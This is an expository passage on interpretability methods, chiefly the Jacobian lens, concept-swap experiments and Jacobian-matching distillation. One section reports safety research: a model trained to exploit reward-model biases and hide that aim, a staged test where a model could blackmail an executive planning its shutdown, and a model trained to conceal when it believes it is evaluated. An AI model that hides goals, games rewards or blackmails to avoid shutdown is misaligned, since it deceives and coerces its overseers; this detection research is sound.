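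The result also depends on the choice of prompts. A component that detects that a verb should come next has the same value after "The keys on the cabinet" as after "The key on the cabinet". Then $h'-h=0$, so the patched effect and the estimated effect are both zero, although the model might not produce a verb at all without the component. Averaging over many prompts hides other features, such as one that responds only to a particular name.

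Researchers can find some of these blind spots by reversing the patch, copying features from the first prompt into a run on the second. This tests whether a feature is enough to restore the behaviour, rather than whether the behaviour needs it. With the score $\max(x_1,x_2)$, restoring either feature raises the score from 0 to 1, so the backups that the original patch missed now get full credit. With $\min(x_1,x_2)$, removing either feature lowers the score by 1, but restoring either one alone has no effect.

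## The Jacobian lens: averaged derivatives that name concepts in a language model

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, turns any activation in the middle of a language model into a ranked list of words, using the model's derivatives averaged over a thousand ordinary texts. The top words should be the ones that the activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later. Unlike attribution patching, whose estimates apply only to the two prompts a researcher chooses, the J-lens doesn't require choosing a pair of prompts or a score.

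Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens lists at the middle layers. This suggests that the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

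### From an activation to a list of words

At each token position, the residual stream is a vector that starts by encoding little more than the current token, and every layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits for the next token. An activation from a middle layer hasn't gone through the remaining layers, so multiplying it by $W_U$ directly may give nonsense. The J-lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix that approximates the effect of the remaining layers.

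Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to it affects the final-layer residual stream at the same position and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. To first order, a Jacobian describes each of these effects, and the J-lens averages them:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

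The prompts are 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, from text similar to what models see in their initial training. Each sequence has 8,256 pairs of positions with $t'\ge t$. The result is one square matrix per layer, and the readout of an activation is

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where "norm" is the model's own final normalisation. The softmax doesn't change the order of the words, so it makes no difference to the ranking.

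Computing a full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output. The outputs here are the components of the final residual stream, and a large model has thousands of them. Gurnee and colleagues start each pass with a 1 in the chosen component at every position, so a single pass adds up the effects on all later positions. This is still a lot of computation, but it's done only once per model. After that, a readout takes little more than a matrix multiplication.

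The method also gives each word a direction at each layer, the vector $v_w$ in row $w$ of $W_U J_\ell$. Apart from the normalisation, the word's score is $v_w\cdot h_\ell$. The vector is much like a CAV, except that it comes from derivatives instead of example pictures. The score is a form of gradient times input, but the gradient is averaged over other texts instead of computed on this prompt. A high score therefore indicates what such an activation usually does, and isn't by itself evidence that the activation did so here.

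### What the average keeps and what it loses

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes an activation's general tendency to make the model output a word with effects specific to that prompt. For example, a direction might raise the logit of "spider" by 1 in every context and the logit of "8" by 5 only in the 1% of contexts about legs. On a prompt about legs, the Jacobian ranks "8" above "spider". Averaged over all contexts, the effects are 1 for "spider" and 0.05 for "8", so the concept ranks first and the effect specific to legs nearly disappears.

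The same averaging can hide real effects. If a direction raises a word's logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest, the average is 0, even though the direction affects the logit in every context. A direction that represents negation might behave like this, raising the logit of "good" in some sentences and lowering it in others.

Averaging can also make a rare effect look like a general one. A direction that raises a logit by 100 in 1% of contexts and does nothing in the others has an average effect of 1, the same as a direction that raises it by 1 every time. Their median effects would be 0 and 1. Gurnee and colleagues compared the mean with the median because some of their Jacobians contained extreme values. The results were similar, which is some evidence that outliers don't produce most of the readouts. They also found that 10 prompts were enough to beat the older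 lenses, and that using all 1,000 brought modest further gains.

Averaging can also help with saturation. In the saturating function from earlier, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the slope at $x=2$ is 0, so gradient times input wrongly gives a contribution of 0. If the values of $x$ in the corpus are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. This works only because the spread happens to give the same average slope as the path that integrated gradients would take. At $x=0.5$, the same average slope gives a contribution of 0.25, but the correct value is 0.5.

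### Other ways to replace the remaining layers with a matrix

The oldest method of this kind is the *logit lens*, which multiplies the middle activation directly by $W_U$. This is equivalent to using the identity matrix for $J_\ell$, and it works if the middle layers represent words in the same coordinates as the last layer. Late layers roughly share those coordinates, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and few additions remain.

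The *tuned lens* fits a matrix and a constant vector for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. Because the fit is statistical, it can rely on anything in the activation that correlates with the output, whether or not the later layers use it.

The three lenses give different results on a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. In the J-lens lists, the top entry changes from "color" to "Mars" to "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but gives uninterpretable fragments below layer 58 (on a scale from 0 to 100). The tuned lens has "red" at the top from layer 38 onward, so a user would miss the intermediate step of identifying Mars.

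Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate concept in advance. The J-lens ranked the concepts highest on all six, beating the logit lens modestly on two and substantially on four. On two-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept disturbed the output about twice as much as ablating the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. The J-lens was worst at predicting the model's next token, and the tuned lens was best. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens's poor prediction a virtue, which is fair if the aim is to find intermediate steps, though they chose the six tasks with that aim in mind. They still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

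The tuned lens's success at prediction can also be rather uninformative about the input. In roughly the first third of the layers, its matrix is close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from the constant vector, which is the same for every input.

Hernandez and colleagues had already averaged Jacobians in 2023, one relation at a time, using a handful of examples to estimate a linear map from a subject's representation to that of a related object. The map for "plays the instrument" leads from Miles Davis to "trumpet". One can measure a map's faithfulness by how often it gives the same object as the full model. The J-lens uses the same approximation for a different purpose. Given a representation of France, a map for capital cities should return "Paris", whereas the J-lens should return "France" whatever the prompt asks about it.

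By contrast, each of Golden's exact linear maps describes a single prompt. As in RelP, the backward pass treats quantities such as the attention weights as constants. In a network without biases, multiplying the resulting "detached" Jacobian by the input reproduces the output exactly.

But the detached Jacobian isn't the true derivative. Like the weight in the self-explaining network for $x^2$, it can reproduce the output exactly without correctly predicting how the output responds to changes in the input. It also applies only to the prompt it was computed for. The J-lens uses the same matrix for every prompt, though it is never exact.

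### Swapping one word for another

A readout may be sensible even if the model makes no use of the directions behind it. To test whether the model uses them, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two words inside an activation. They put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V=[v_s\;v_w]$, find the activation's coordinates along them with the pseudo-inverse, $c = V^{+}h$, and set

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),$$

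where $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates. If the lens vectors are $(1,0,0)$ for "spider" and $(0,1,0)$ for "ant", the activation $(3,1,7)$ becomes $(1,3,7)$. Everything outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same. When they made this swap on the question about legs, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

For a larger test, they asked the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, they ranked ten candidates by their J-lens scores and by their next-token logits. The two rankings usually correlated strongly, and more so in later layers. This agreement is expected because the lens is built from derivatives of the output, so it serves as a check that the lens works as designed. They then swapped the lens vector of the model's choice for that of an item outside its ten most likely outputs. In 88% of trials,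 the new item reached the top five.

A concept's representation contains much more than its lens vector. To measure how much of it matters, the researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the concept, recorded the activation before the model's reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting concept vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors with no negative weights, and a remainder. The limit of 16 is essential because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so enough lens vectors could reconstruct almost any concept vector. The lens component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

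They also split representations of the unspoken step in 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider, this time using 25 lens vectors, which accounted for 10–15% of the variance. The table shows how often each kind of swap succeeded. A swap in the two-step questions counted as successful if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's first choice.

| What the swap changes | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
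|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The concept's lens component | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the remainder works by changing the lens coordinates in later layers. When they prevented those changes, nearly all of the remainder's effect disappeared.

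The results for naming items are less surprising than they look, because a lens vector is built from the average effect on a word's logit. A swap along it ought to make the model say the word, and the remainder is what is left after removing such directions. Gurnee and colleagues also rescaled the changes to the same size. A component with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the full vector's length, so the rescaling enlarged it nearly four times as much as the remainder. The percentages therefore compare directions and don't measure how much each part contributes at its normal size.

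The two-step questions are better evidence, because the swapped word never has to appear in the output. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers, as expected if the model identifies the animal first and then uses it. If the animal swap worked because the vector for "spider" contained a little of the vector for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

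In another test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 sentence templates, such as "the capital of France is". Of 192 swaps, 76 changed the answer as intended, and doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101. Most failures involved concepts whose lens vectors were only weakly active before the swap, especially numbers. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

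A word can also appear in the list when the task doesn't depend on it. When the model read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation remained fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages. Treating the list as an attribution would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the word mattered to all three tasks.

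Gurnee and colleagues conclude from experiments like these that sparse combinations of lens vectors have a role in language models similar to that of a "global workspace" in the brain. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes through a shared channel of limited capacity. They base the comparison on evidence that the model can report these combinations, partly control them when instructed, and use them in many different tasks, while routine processing mostly bypasses them. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and they concede that a single pass through a transformer has no recurrent loops and no clearly separate processors competing for access. Those who think consciousness requires such loops, or a biological substrate, have reason to reject the comparison.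 Another objection is that the vectors were selected for their effect on speech, so the finding that the model can report them partly follows from how they were chosen. Whether or not "workspace" is the right name, the swaps in the reasoning tasks are good evidence that different computations use the same directions.

### When the average slope is the slope of the best line

It isn't obvious why an average of local slopes should say anything useful about a whole activation, which is far from a small change. A result in statistics, *Stein's identity*, gives a partial answer. In one dimension, let $x$ have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $p$ be its density, which satisfies $p'(x) = -x\,p(x)$. For a smooth function $g$ that doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts gives

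$$\mathbb{E}[g'(x)] = \int g'(x)\,p(x)\,dx = -\int g(x)\,p'(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}[x\,g(x)] .$$

The right-hand side is also the slope of the least-squares line for $g$, because that slope is the covariance of $x$ and $g(x)$ divided by the variance of $x$, which is 1. For $g(x)=x^3$, the average slope $\mathbb{E}[3x^2]$ and the slope of the least-squares line $\mathbb{E}[x^4]$ are both 3. This match depends on $x$ being normally distributed. If $x$ is instead uniform between $-1$ and $1$, the average slope of $x^3$ is 1, but the least-squares line has a slope of 0.6.

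Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply the version for many dimensions to the J-lens. Let $f$ be the function from a middle activation to the average final-layer state at that position and later ones. If the activations have a normal distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h),h\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

and the right-hand side is the matrix of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$. Under these conditions, the J-lens would be as good a linear summary of the remaining layers as any.

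Errors arise because real activations aren't normally distributed and because no straight line can exactly match a curved function. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both kinds of error were larger in earlier layers, which may explain why J-lens readouts there are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to find it. The new measurements make a failure of the lens more plausible but don't rule out the other explanation. The theoretical total that Yan and colleagues compare with the measured error is hard to interpret because it adds a squared prediction error to a squared difference between matrices, which has different units.

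The two matrices can also differ because the final state depends on more than one activation, even if every activation is normally distributed. Suppose the model copies its answer from an earlier position and doesn't use $h$, but $h$ is correlated with the answer. The derivative with respect to $h$ is then 0, but the best linear fit has a nonzero slope. The tuned lens would use this correlation and the J-lens would not, which is much of the reason to prefer the J-lens for finding what the model uses.

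Yan and colleagues also measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions in the average, and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a neighbour, and others involved a few positions that affected, or depended on, many others. When they rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians, their measure of how widely the intermediate concepts appeared in the readouts rose from 18.7 to 22.1, averaged over six tasks. With only the top 1%, it fell to 16.5. The filter didn't help on two-step questions.

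Using only the effect of each position on itself gave 17.1, not far below the full average, although these same-position pairs make up less than 2% of all pairs in a 128-token sequence. Leaving them out gave 15.0. Gurnee and colleagues had likewise found that the method worked about equally well with several choices of target position. These results make the J-lens look more like a corrected logit lens, and less like a forecast of distant words, than its formula suggests. Yan and colleagues call their work unfinished, and they tested only one fairly small model.

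### Concepts longer than one token

The clearest limit of the J-lens is that it has only one vector per vocabulary token, and many concepts have no single token. In a test where a model could blackmail someone, the lens's list of tokens contained "black", and the reader had to guess the rest. The list is also unordered. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear, but the list doesn't show how the model connects them. Gurnee and colleagues add that some readouts make no sense to them, and that they don't know why.

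They propose a *template lens* for longer words, which relies on Stein's identity in the opposite direction. For each of about 12,700 words, a model writes short passages that lead up to the word without containing it. If $\mu_w$ is the average activation at the end of those passages, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, the word's vector is

$$t_w = (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu),$$

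where $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. By Stein's identity, this approximates the average gradient of the probability of saying the word, up to a scale factor, without anyone computing a derivative. The template lens did find "blackmail". But since it is a statistical fit, it sometimes jumps to the answer as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

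Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid the fixed list. Their Concept Lens takes promising first tokens from a J-lens readout, such as "black", and has the model complete each one into a candidate such as "black hole", with the original prompt as context. It then puts each candidate into a fixed text with an instruction to remember the concept, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris. The activations during that sentence, minus their usual values, serve as the concept's vector. The method uses the averaged Jacobians to map this vector to the layer under study, then ranks the candidates by how well they match the original activation.

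Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts, each with an unspoken concept several tokens long, in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. With first tokens from the J-lens, the right concept was among the top ten in 36.6% of cases, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Taking first tokens from the R-lens, another recent lens for single tokens, raised the figure to 54.5%. The J-lens may therefore not be the best source of first tokens, even though it beat the older lenses.

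Most failures happened because the method never proposed the right concept. When Gong and colleagues added it to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and lens. The proposals also depend heavily on the prompt. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time, so a sensible proposal may reflect what can be inferred from the text. The evidence about the activation comes from the ranking, which doesn't account for how likely the model was to propose each candidate.

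Another way to represent a broader concept is to combine the vectors of several words. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) do this for uncertainty. They average the lens vectors of words that express doubt, subtract the average for words that express certainty, and repeat this for four kinds of uncertainty, including ambiguity and conflicting evidence. As with a CAV, the user chooses the concept, but defines it by listing words instead of collecting examples.

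Pushing activations along these directions made models hesitate even on simple questions. Braun and colleagues also combined the directions into a score for predicting which answers are wrong, and it did better than established methods across three reasoning models and four benchmarks. The score multiplies the match with the uncertainty directions by the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. That entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty and needs no Jacobian, so the score's success can't be attributed to the lens alone.

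### Looking for thoughts that a model doesn't state

One use of the J-lens is to find out what a model has recognised but not mentioned. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and to hide this aim. The J-lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". The two words never appeared in the top 25 for a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens found neither word in the misaligned model at the same point.

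The researchers also studied whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 realises that it is in a test. In a staged scenario, the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readouts. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This is direct evidence that the directions affect the model's behaviour in that scenario.

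Detecting such awareness in individual responses is harder. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and to avoid mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign labels each response. The researchers then tried to use activations from just before the model began to reason to predict whether the sign would appear.

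With the J-lens, they added up the readout's probabilities for words about evaluation, and in some versions subtracted the probabilities for words about ordinary use. They tried 22 versions. The table shows results for the one they label as Anthropic's and the best one, which used a longer word list and the subtraction. The figures are AUCs, the probability that a random response with the sign scores higher than a random response without it, so 0.5 is chance.

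| Benchmark | Anthropic's version | Longer word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Even 0.717 probably overstates how well the method works, because it is the best of 22 attempts. The BBH figure is also suspect, because the prompts in that benchmark begin with one of two words, and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians are 0.519 and 0.657.

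However, Donnelly and colleagues computed the averaged Jacobian on the original model and applied it to the retrained one, whose later layers may work differently. The other methods they tried did no better. The best of ten linear probes had a median of 0.661, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations had 0.632. The large difference between the two word lists suggests that part of the difficulty is knowing which words to look for. The hidden aim in the earlier experiment was easier to find in this respect, because it was present in every reply and comparing the model with an ordinary one was enough to reveal it.

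## Training a student to match a teacher's Jacobian

The averaged Jacobian that Donnelly and colleagues carried over to a retrained model is a good guide only if both models respond to small changes in much the same way. Engineers can try to train for this similarity. In *distillation*, a *student* network learns to imitate a trained *teacher* network, usually by reproducing the teacher's outputs. *Jacobian matching* trains the student to reproduce the teacher's derivatives as well.

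Most people who have tried Jacobian matching wanted small, accurate networks that need little training data. But it would also be useful for explanation, because if a student's Jacobian matched the teacher's, the student's gradients would describe the teacher too.

### Why the Jacobians of different networks are comparable

The Jacobian of a classifier's logits with respect to its input has one row per class and one column per input value. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so the Jacobian is 100 by 3,072 whatever the network's depth. Weights and hidden features have no such common format. Even two networks of the same design can have the same hidden units in a different order, so that their weights differ but their Jacobians are identical. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, give these properties as reasons to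 compare Jacobians, and add that outputs share them.

The two networks need the same inputs, which is a problem for text. Tokens are discrete, so researchers differentiate with respect to the embeddings, and two language models can have embeddings of different dimensions. In *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks*, Jafari, Rezagholizadeh and Ghodsi (2023) convert the student's embeddings into the teacher's with a matrix, which they calculate from the two models' embedding tables using a pseudo-inverse.

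### From small derivatives to matching ones

The earliest work in this line made derivatives smaller instead of matching them. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) wanted small changes in an input not to change the output, so they added a term that depends on the Jacobian to the usual training error. Training with this term takes two rounds of backpropagation, one to compute the gradient with respect to the input and another to compute how that gradient depends on the weights. Flake and Pearlmutter later developed J-prop, a more general algorithm that can train a network to have any specified first derivatives.

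A teacher network is a convenient source of target derivatives for a student. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) computed the gradient of each network's classification loss with respect to the image and penalised the distance between the student's gradient and the teacher's. They called this *gradient-based attention transfer* because they treated the pixels that affect a network's output as the ones it "pays attention" to. On CIFAR-10, an image benchmark with 10 classes, the method lowered a small student's error from 13.5% to 12.1%. But penalising the size of the student's own gradient, with no teacher, lowered it to 12.5%. The 0.4-point difference comes from single runs, so the teacher's gradient may have contributed very little.

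By the chain rule, the gradient of the classification error is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. Each weight is the predicted probability of a class minus its correct value, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the teacher gives the right class a probability of 99.9%, no weight is larger than 0.001 in magnitude, and the teacher's gradient is close to zero almost regardless of its Jacobian. Matching that gradient is then much the same as shrinking the student's gradient. Even so, *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) uses gradients of the classification error to transfer a teacher's robustness against deliberately altered images to a student.

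Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, match the derivatives of the outputs themselves. With squared errors, teacher $T$, student $S$ and training inputs $x_i$, their loss is

$$\sum_i \Big[\lVert S(x_i)-T(x_i)\rVert^2 + \lVert J_S(x_i)-J_T(x_i)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (The name comes from Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions includes the distance between their derivatives.) An exact copy of the teacher has a loss of zero. This isn't true of attention transfer, which adds the gradient penalty to the student's own classification error, so that a student can sometimes lower its loss by departing from the teacher.

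Knowing a function's derivatives can greatly reduce the number of points needed to identify it. A cubic polynomial has four coefficients, so identifying it takes its values at four points, or its values and slopes at two. A linear function of 3,072 inputs takes 3,073 values to identify, or one value and one gradient. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so one might hope for a similar saving, but the pieces share weights and the argument is only suggestive, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge.

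They first trained networks to approximate seven standard test functions of two variables. Adding the derivatives lowered the error on new points for six of them, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was Ackley's function, which is so bumpy that it is hard to infer its shape from the slopes at a few points. With enough points, the derivatives helped there too. They then used recorded frames to distill networks that play three Atari games into smaller ones. Students trained with derivatives behaved more like the teacher in new episodes, especially when trained on few frames, though the difference was small in Pong.

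Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network can approximate any smooth function and its derivatives as closely as one likes, though reaching the target exactly may be impossible. According to *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020), training can bring a network ever closer to some functions while its weights keep growing, although the weights grew slowly in the paper's experiments. Czarnecki and colleagues also show that for any finite set of points, and any choice of values and slopes at those points, there is a ReLU network that has them. Perfect agreement on the training images therefore doesn't prove that the student's Jacobian matches the teacher's anywhere else.

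### Matching outputs under noise

Srinivas and Fleuret ask how Jacobian matching relates to ordinary distillation and which measure of the mismatch to use. They answer both questions by considering the effect of adding a little noise to the inputs.

For a single output, let $d(x)=T(x)-S(x)$ be the difference between the two networks. Add a random vector $\xi$ to the input, with independent normal entries of mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. To first order, $d(x+\xi)\approx d(x)+\xi\cdot\nabla d(x)$, and squaring this gives

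$$d(x)^2 + 2\,d(x)\,\xi\cdot\nabla d(x) + \big(\xi\cdot\nabla d(x)\big)^2 .$$

The middle term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, products of two different entries of $\xi$ also average to zero, and each squared entry averages to $\sigma^2$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(T(x+\xi)-S(x+\xi))^2\big] \approx (T(x)-S(x))^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert\nabla T(x)-\nabla S(x)\rVert^2 .$$

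With several outputs, these equations are summed, and the last term becomes $\sigma^2\lVert J_T-J_S\rVert^2$. So a student that learns to match the teacher's outputs on slightly noisy images also learns to match its derivatives. The result also suggests comparing the Jacobians by their squared difference when the student matches outputs by squared error.

For outputs matched by cross-entropy, a common measure of the mismatch between probabilities, the same steps give the term $-\sigma^2\,\nabla T\cdot\nabla S/S$, where $T$ and $S$ are now the teacher's and student's probabilities for one class. Srinivas and Fleuret found such losses less stable than squared errors, and used squared errors for distillation. A possible reason is that a student can lower this term without limit by making its gradient ever larger in the direction of the teacher's gradient. A full second-order expansion contains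 another term, $\sigma^2\,T\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2/(2S^2)$, which would prevent this.

### The term that is missing

The derivation for squared errors leaves out something too. The next term in the expansion of $d(x+\xi)$ is $\tfrac12\xi^\top H\xi$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $d$. Squaring the whole expansion multiplies this by $2d$, and the product has an average of $\sigma^2 d\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The correct expansion is therefore

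$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[d(x+\xi)^2\big] = d^2 + \sigma^2\big(\lVert\nabla d\rVert^2 + d\,\mathrm{tr}(H)\big) + O(\sigma^4).$$

The missing term and the Jacobian term are both proportional to $\sigma^2$, so reducing the noise doesn't make the missing term negligible by comparison. Srinivas and Fleuret give the error in their result as order $\sigma^4$, which is wrong in general.

Suppose the two networks differ by $d(x)=x^2$, at $x=1$. The exact average is

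$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1+\xi)^4\big] = 1+6\sigma^2+3\sigma^4 ,$$

so the coefficient of $\sigma^2$ is 6. The slope of $d$ is 2, and the formula of Srinivas and Fleuret gives $2^2=4$. The missing term is $d$ times its second derivative, $1\times 2=2$.

The term vanishes if the outputs already agree at $x$, because then $d=0$, or if both networks are linear around $x$, because then $H=0$. Srinivas and Fleuret say that the error is exactly zero for piecewise linear networks, such as those with ReLUs, but this requires the noise to stay within one linear piece. For example, if $d(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $x$ is just below 0, both the difference and its slope are 0, so the formula gives zero mismatch under noise. But about half of the noisy inputs land on the rising side, so the average squared difference is about $\sigma^2/2$.

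Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, kept the second-derivative term in a similar analysis of ordinary training, where the target is a label instead of a teacher's output. He showed that the term hardly affects the solution, because at the minimum a flexible enough network outputs the average target up to an error of order $\sigma^2$, which shrinks the term as a whole to order $\sigma^4$. (His printed formula gives the term half its correct weight, as the same check with $x^2$ shows, but the argument doesn't depend on this.) He also pointed out that the term has no lower bound, which makes it unsuitable for a training objective.

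Bishop's argument applies to distillation if the student is flexible enough to copy the teacher. A much smaller student may not be, and then training with noise and matching Jacobians can lead to different students. This is a problem for the claimed equivalence but not for Jacobian matching itself, because the squared difference of the Jacobians is still zero exactly when they agree.

By the same reasoning, training on noisy images without a teacher resembles penalizing the size of the network's own Jacobian, as in double backpropagation. Srinivas and Fleuret tested this on CIFAR-100 with a nine-layer network. The strongest penalty raised accuracy on test images with heavy added noise from 17.7% to 45.0%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 64.8% to 61.4%. The first-order theory is therefore a useful guide even when the noise isn't tiny.

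### Squared differences and cosines

For some of their experiments, Srinivas and Fleuret divide each gradient by its length before comparing them. If $a$ and $b$ are the two gradients and $\theta$ is the angle between them, this loss is

$$\left\lVert \frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert}-\frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert}\right\rVert^2 = 1+1-2\,\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = 2-2\cos\theta .$$

The normalised loss depends only on the angle between the student's gradient and the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's gradient is $(3,4)$. A student with gradient $(30,40)$ has a squared difference of 2,025 from the teacher but a normalised loss of 0. A student with gradient $(4,3)$ has a squared difference of 2 but a normalised loss of 0.08.

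The better measure depends on what the gradients are for. The student with $(30,40)$ ranks the two inputs as the teacher does but is ten times as sensitive to any small change. The student with $(4,3)$ is about as sensitive as the teacher but ranks the inputs in the opposite order. For full Jacobians, researchers often flatten each matrix into a vector and take the cosine between the two vectors. This also ignores scale, and it gives most weight to the outputs with the largest gradients.

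### The cost of a full Jacobian

Computing a full Jacobian for CIFAR-100 takes 100 backward passes per image, one for each class. Training the student then requires further passes to differentiate all these derivatives with respect to its weights. Zagoruyko and Komodakis estimate that for a single gradient, this extra backpropagation takes about as much computation as the first. Memory is also a constraint. In one experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret could process only eight images at a time.

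They therefore match only one row of the Jacobian, the gradient of the logit for the correct class. This keeps the computation for training manageable but does not constrain the other rows. On a picture of a cat, a student could match the teacher's gradient for the "cat" logit and have a very different gradient for "dog". Since the classifier's choice between the two depends on the difference between their logits, the same small change to the picture could then move the student towards "dog" and the teacher away from it.

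Czarnecki and colleagues use random projections instead. At each training step, they draw a random vector $v$ of length 1 with one entry per output, and match the gradients of $v\cdot T(x)$ and $v\cdot S(x)$. If there are $k$ outputs, the average of the squared difference over all such vectors is

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\big\lVert (J_T-J_S)^{\top}v\big\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert J_T-J_S\rVert^2 ,$$

so over many steps the student learns to match every row. Jafari and colleagues object that one still has to compute the full Jacobian before projecting it. That isn't so, because $v\cdot T(x)$ is a single number, and one backward pass gives its gradient. The real price of random projections is that each step contains only partial information about the mismatch.

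### Results with few images and with many

In their main experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret used a nine-layer teacher trained on all of CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class. The teacher classified 64.78% of the test images correctly. They trained a four-layer student on subsets of different sizes, and the table shows the student's test accuracy in per cent.

| What the student learned from | 1 image per class | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
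|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 5.69 | 13.90 | 20.03 | 37.60 | 44.92 | 54.28 |
| Labels and outputs | 12.13 | 26.97 | 33.92 | 46.47 | 50.92 | 56.65 |
| Labels and Jacobians | 6.78 | 23.94 | 32.03 | 45.71 | 51.47 | 53.44 |
| Labels, outputs and Jacobians | 13.78 | 33.39 | 39.55 | 49.49 | 52.43 | 54.57 |

With 5 images per class, adding the teacher's Jacobians to the labels and teacher outputs raised the student's accuracy from 26.97% to 33.39%. The gain shrank with more images, and with the full data the Jacobians lowered accuracy from 56.65% to 54.57%. The labels mattered little, since a student trained with 5 images per class on only the teacher's outputs and Jacobians reached 33.31%.

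Derivatives help most when images are scarce, probably because they give the student information about how the teacher behaves between the training images. Srinivas and Fleuret don't explain why accuracy fell with the full data. One plausible cause is that a student with four layers can't minimize every term of the loss at once, and each term had a fixed weight of 1. A smaller weight on the Jacobian term might have prevented the drop.

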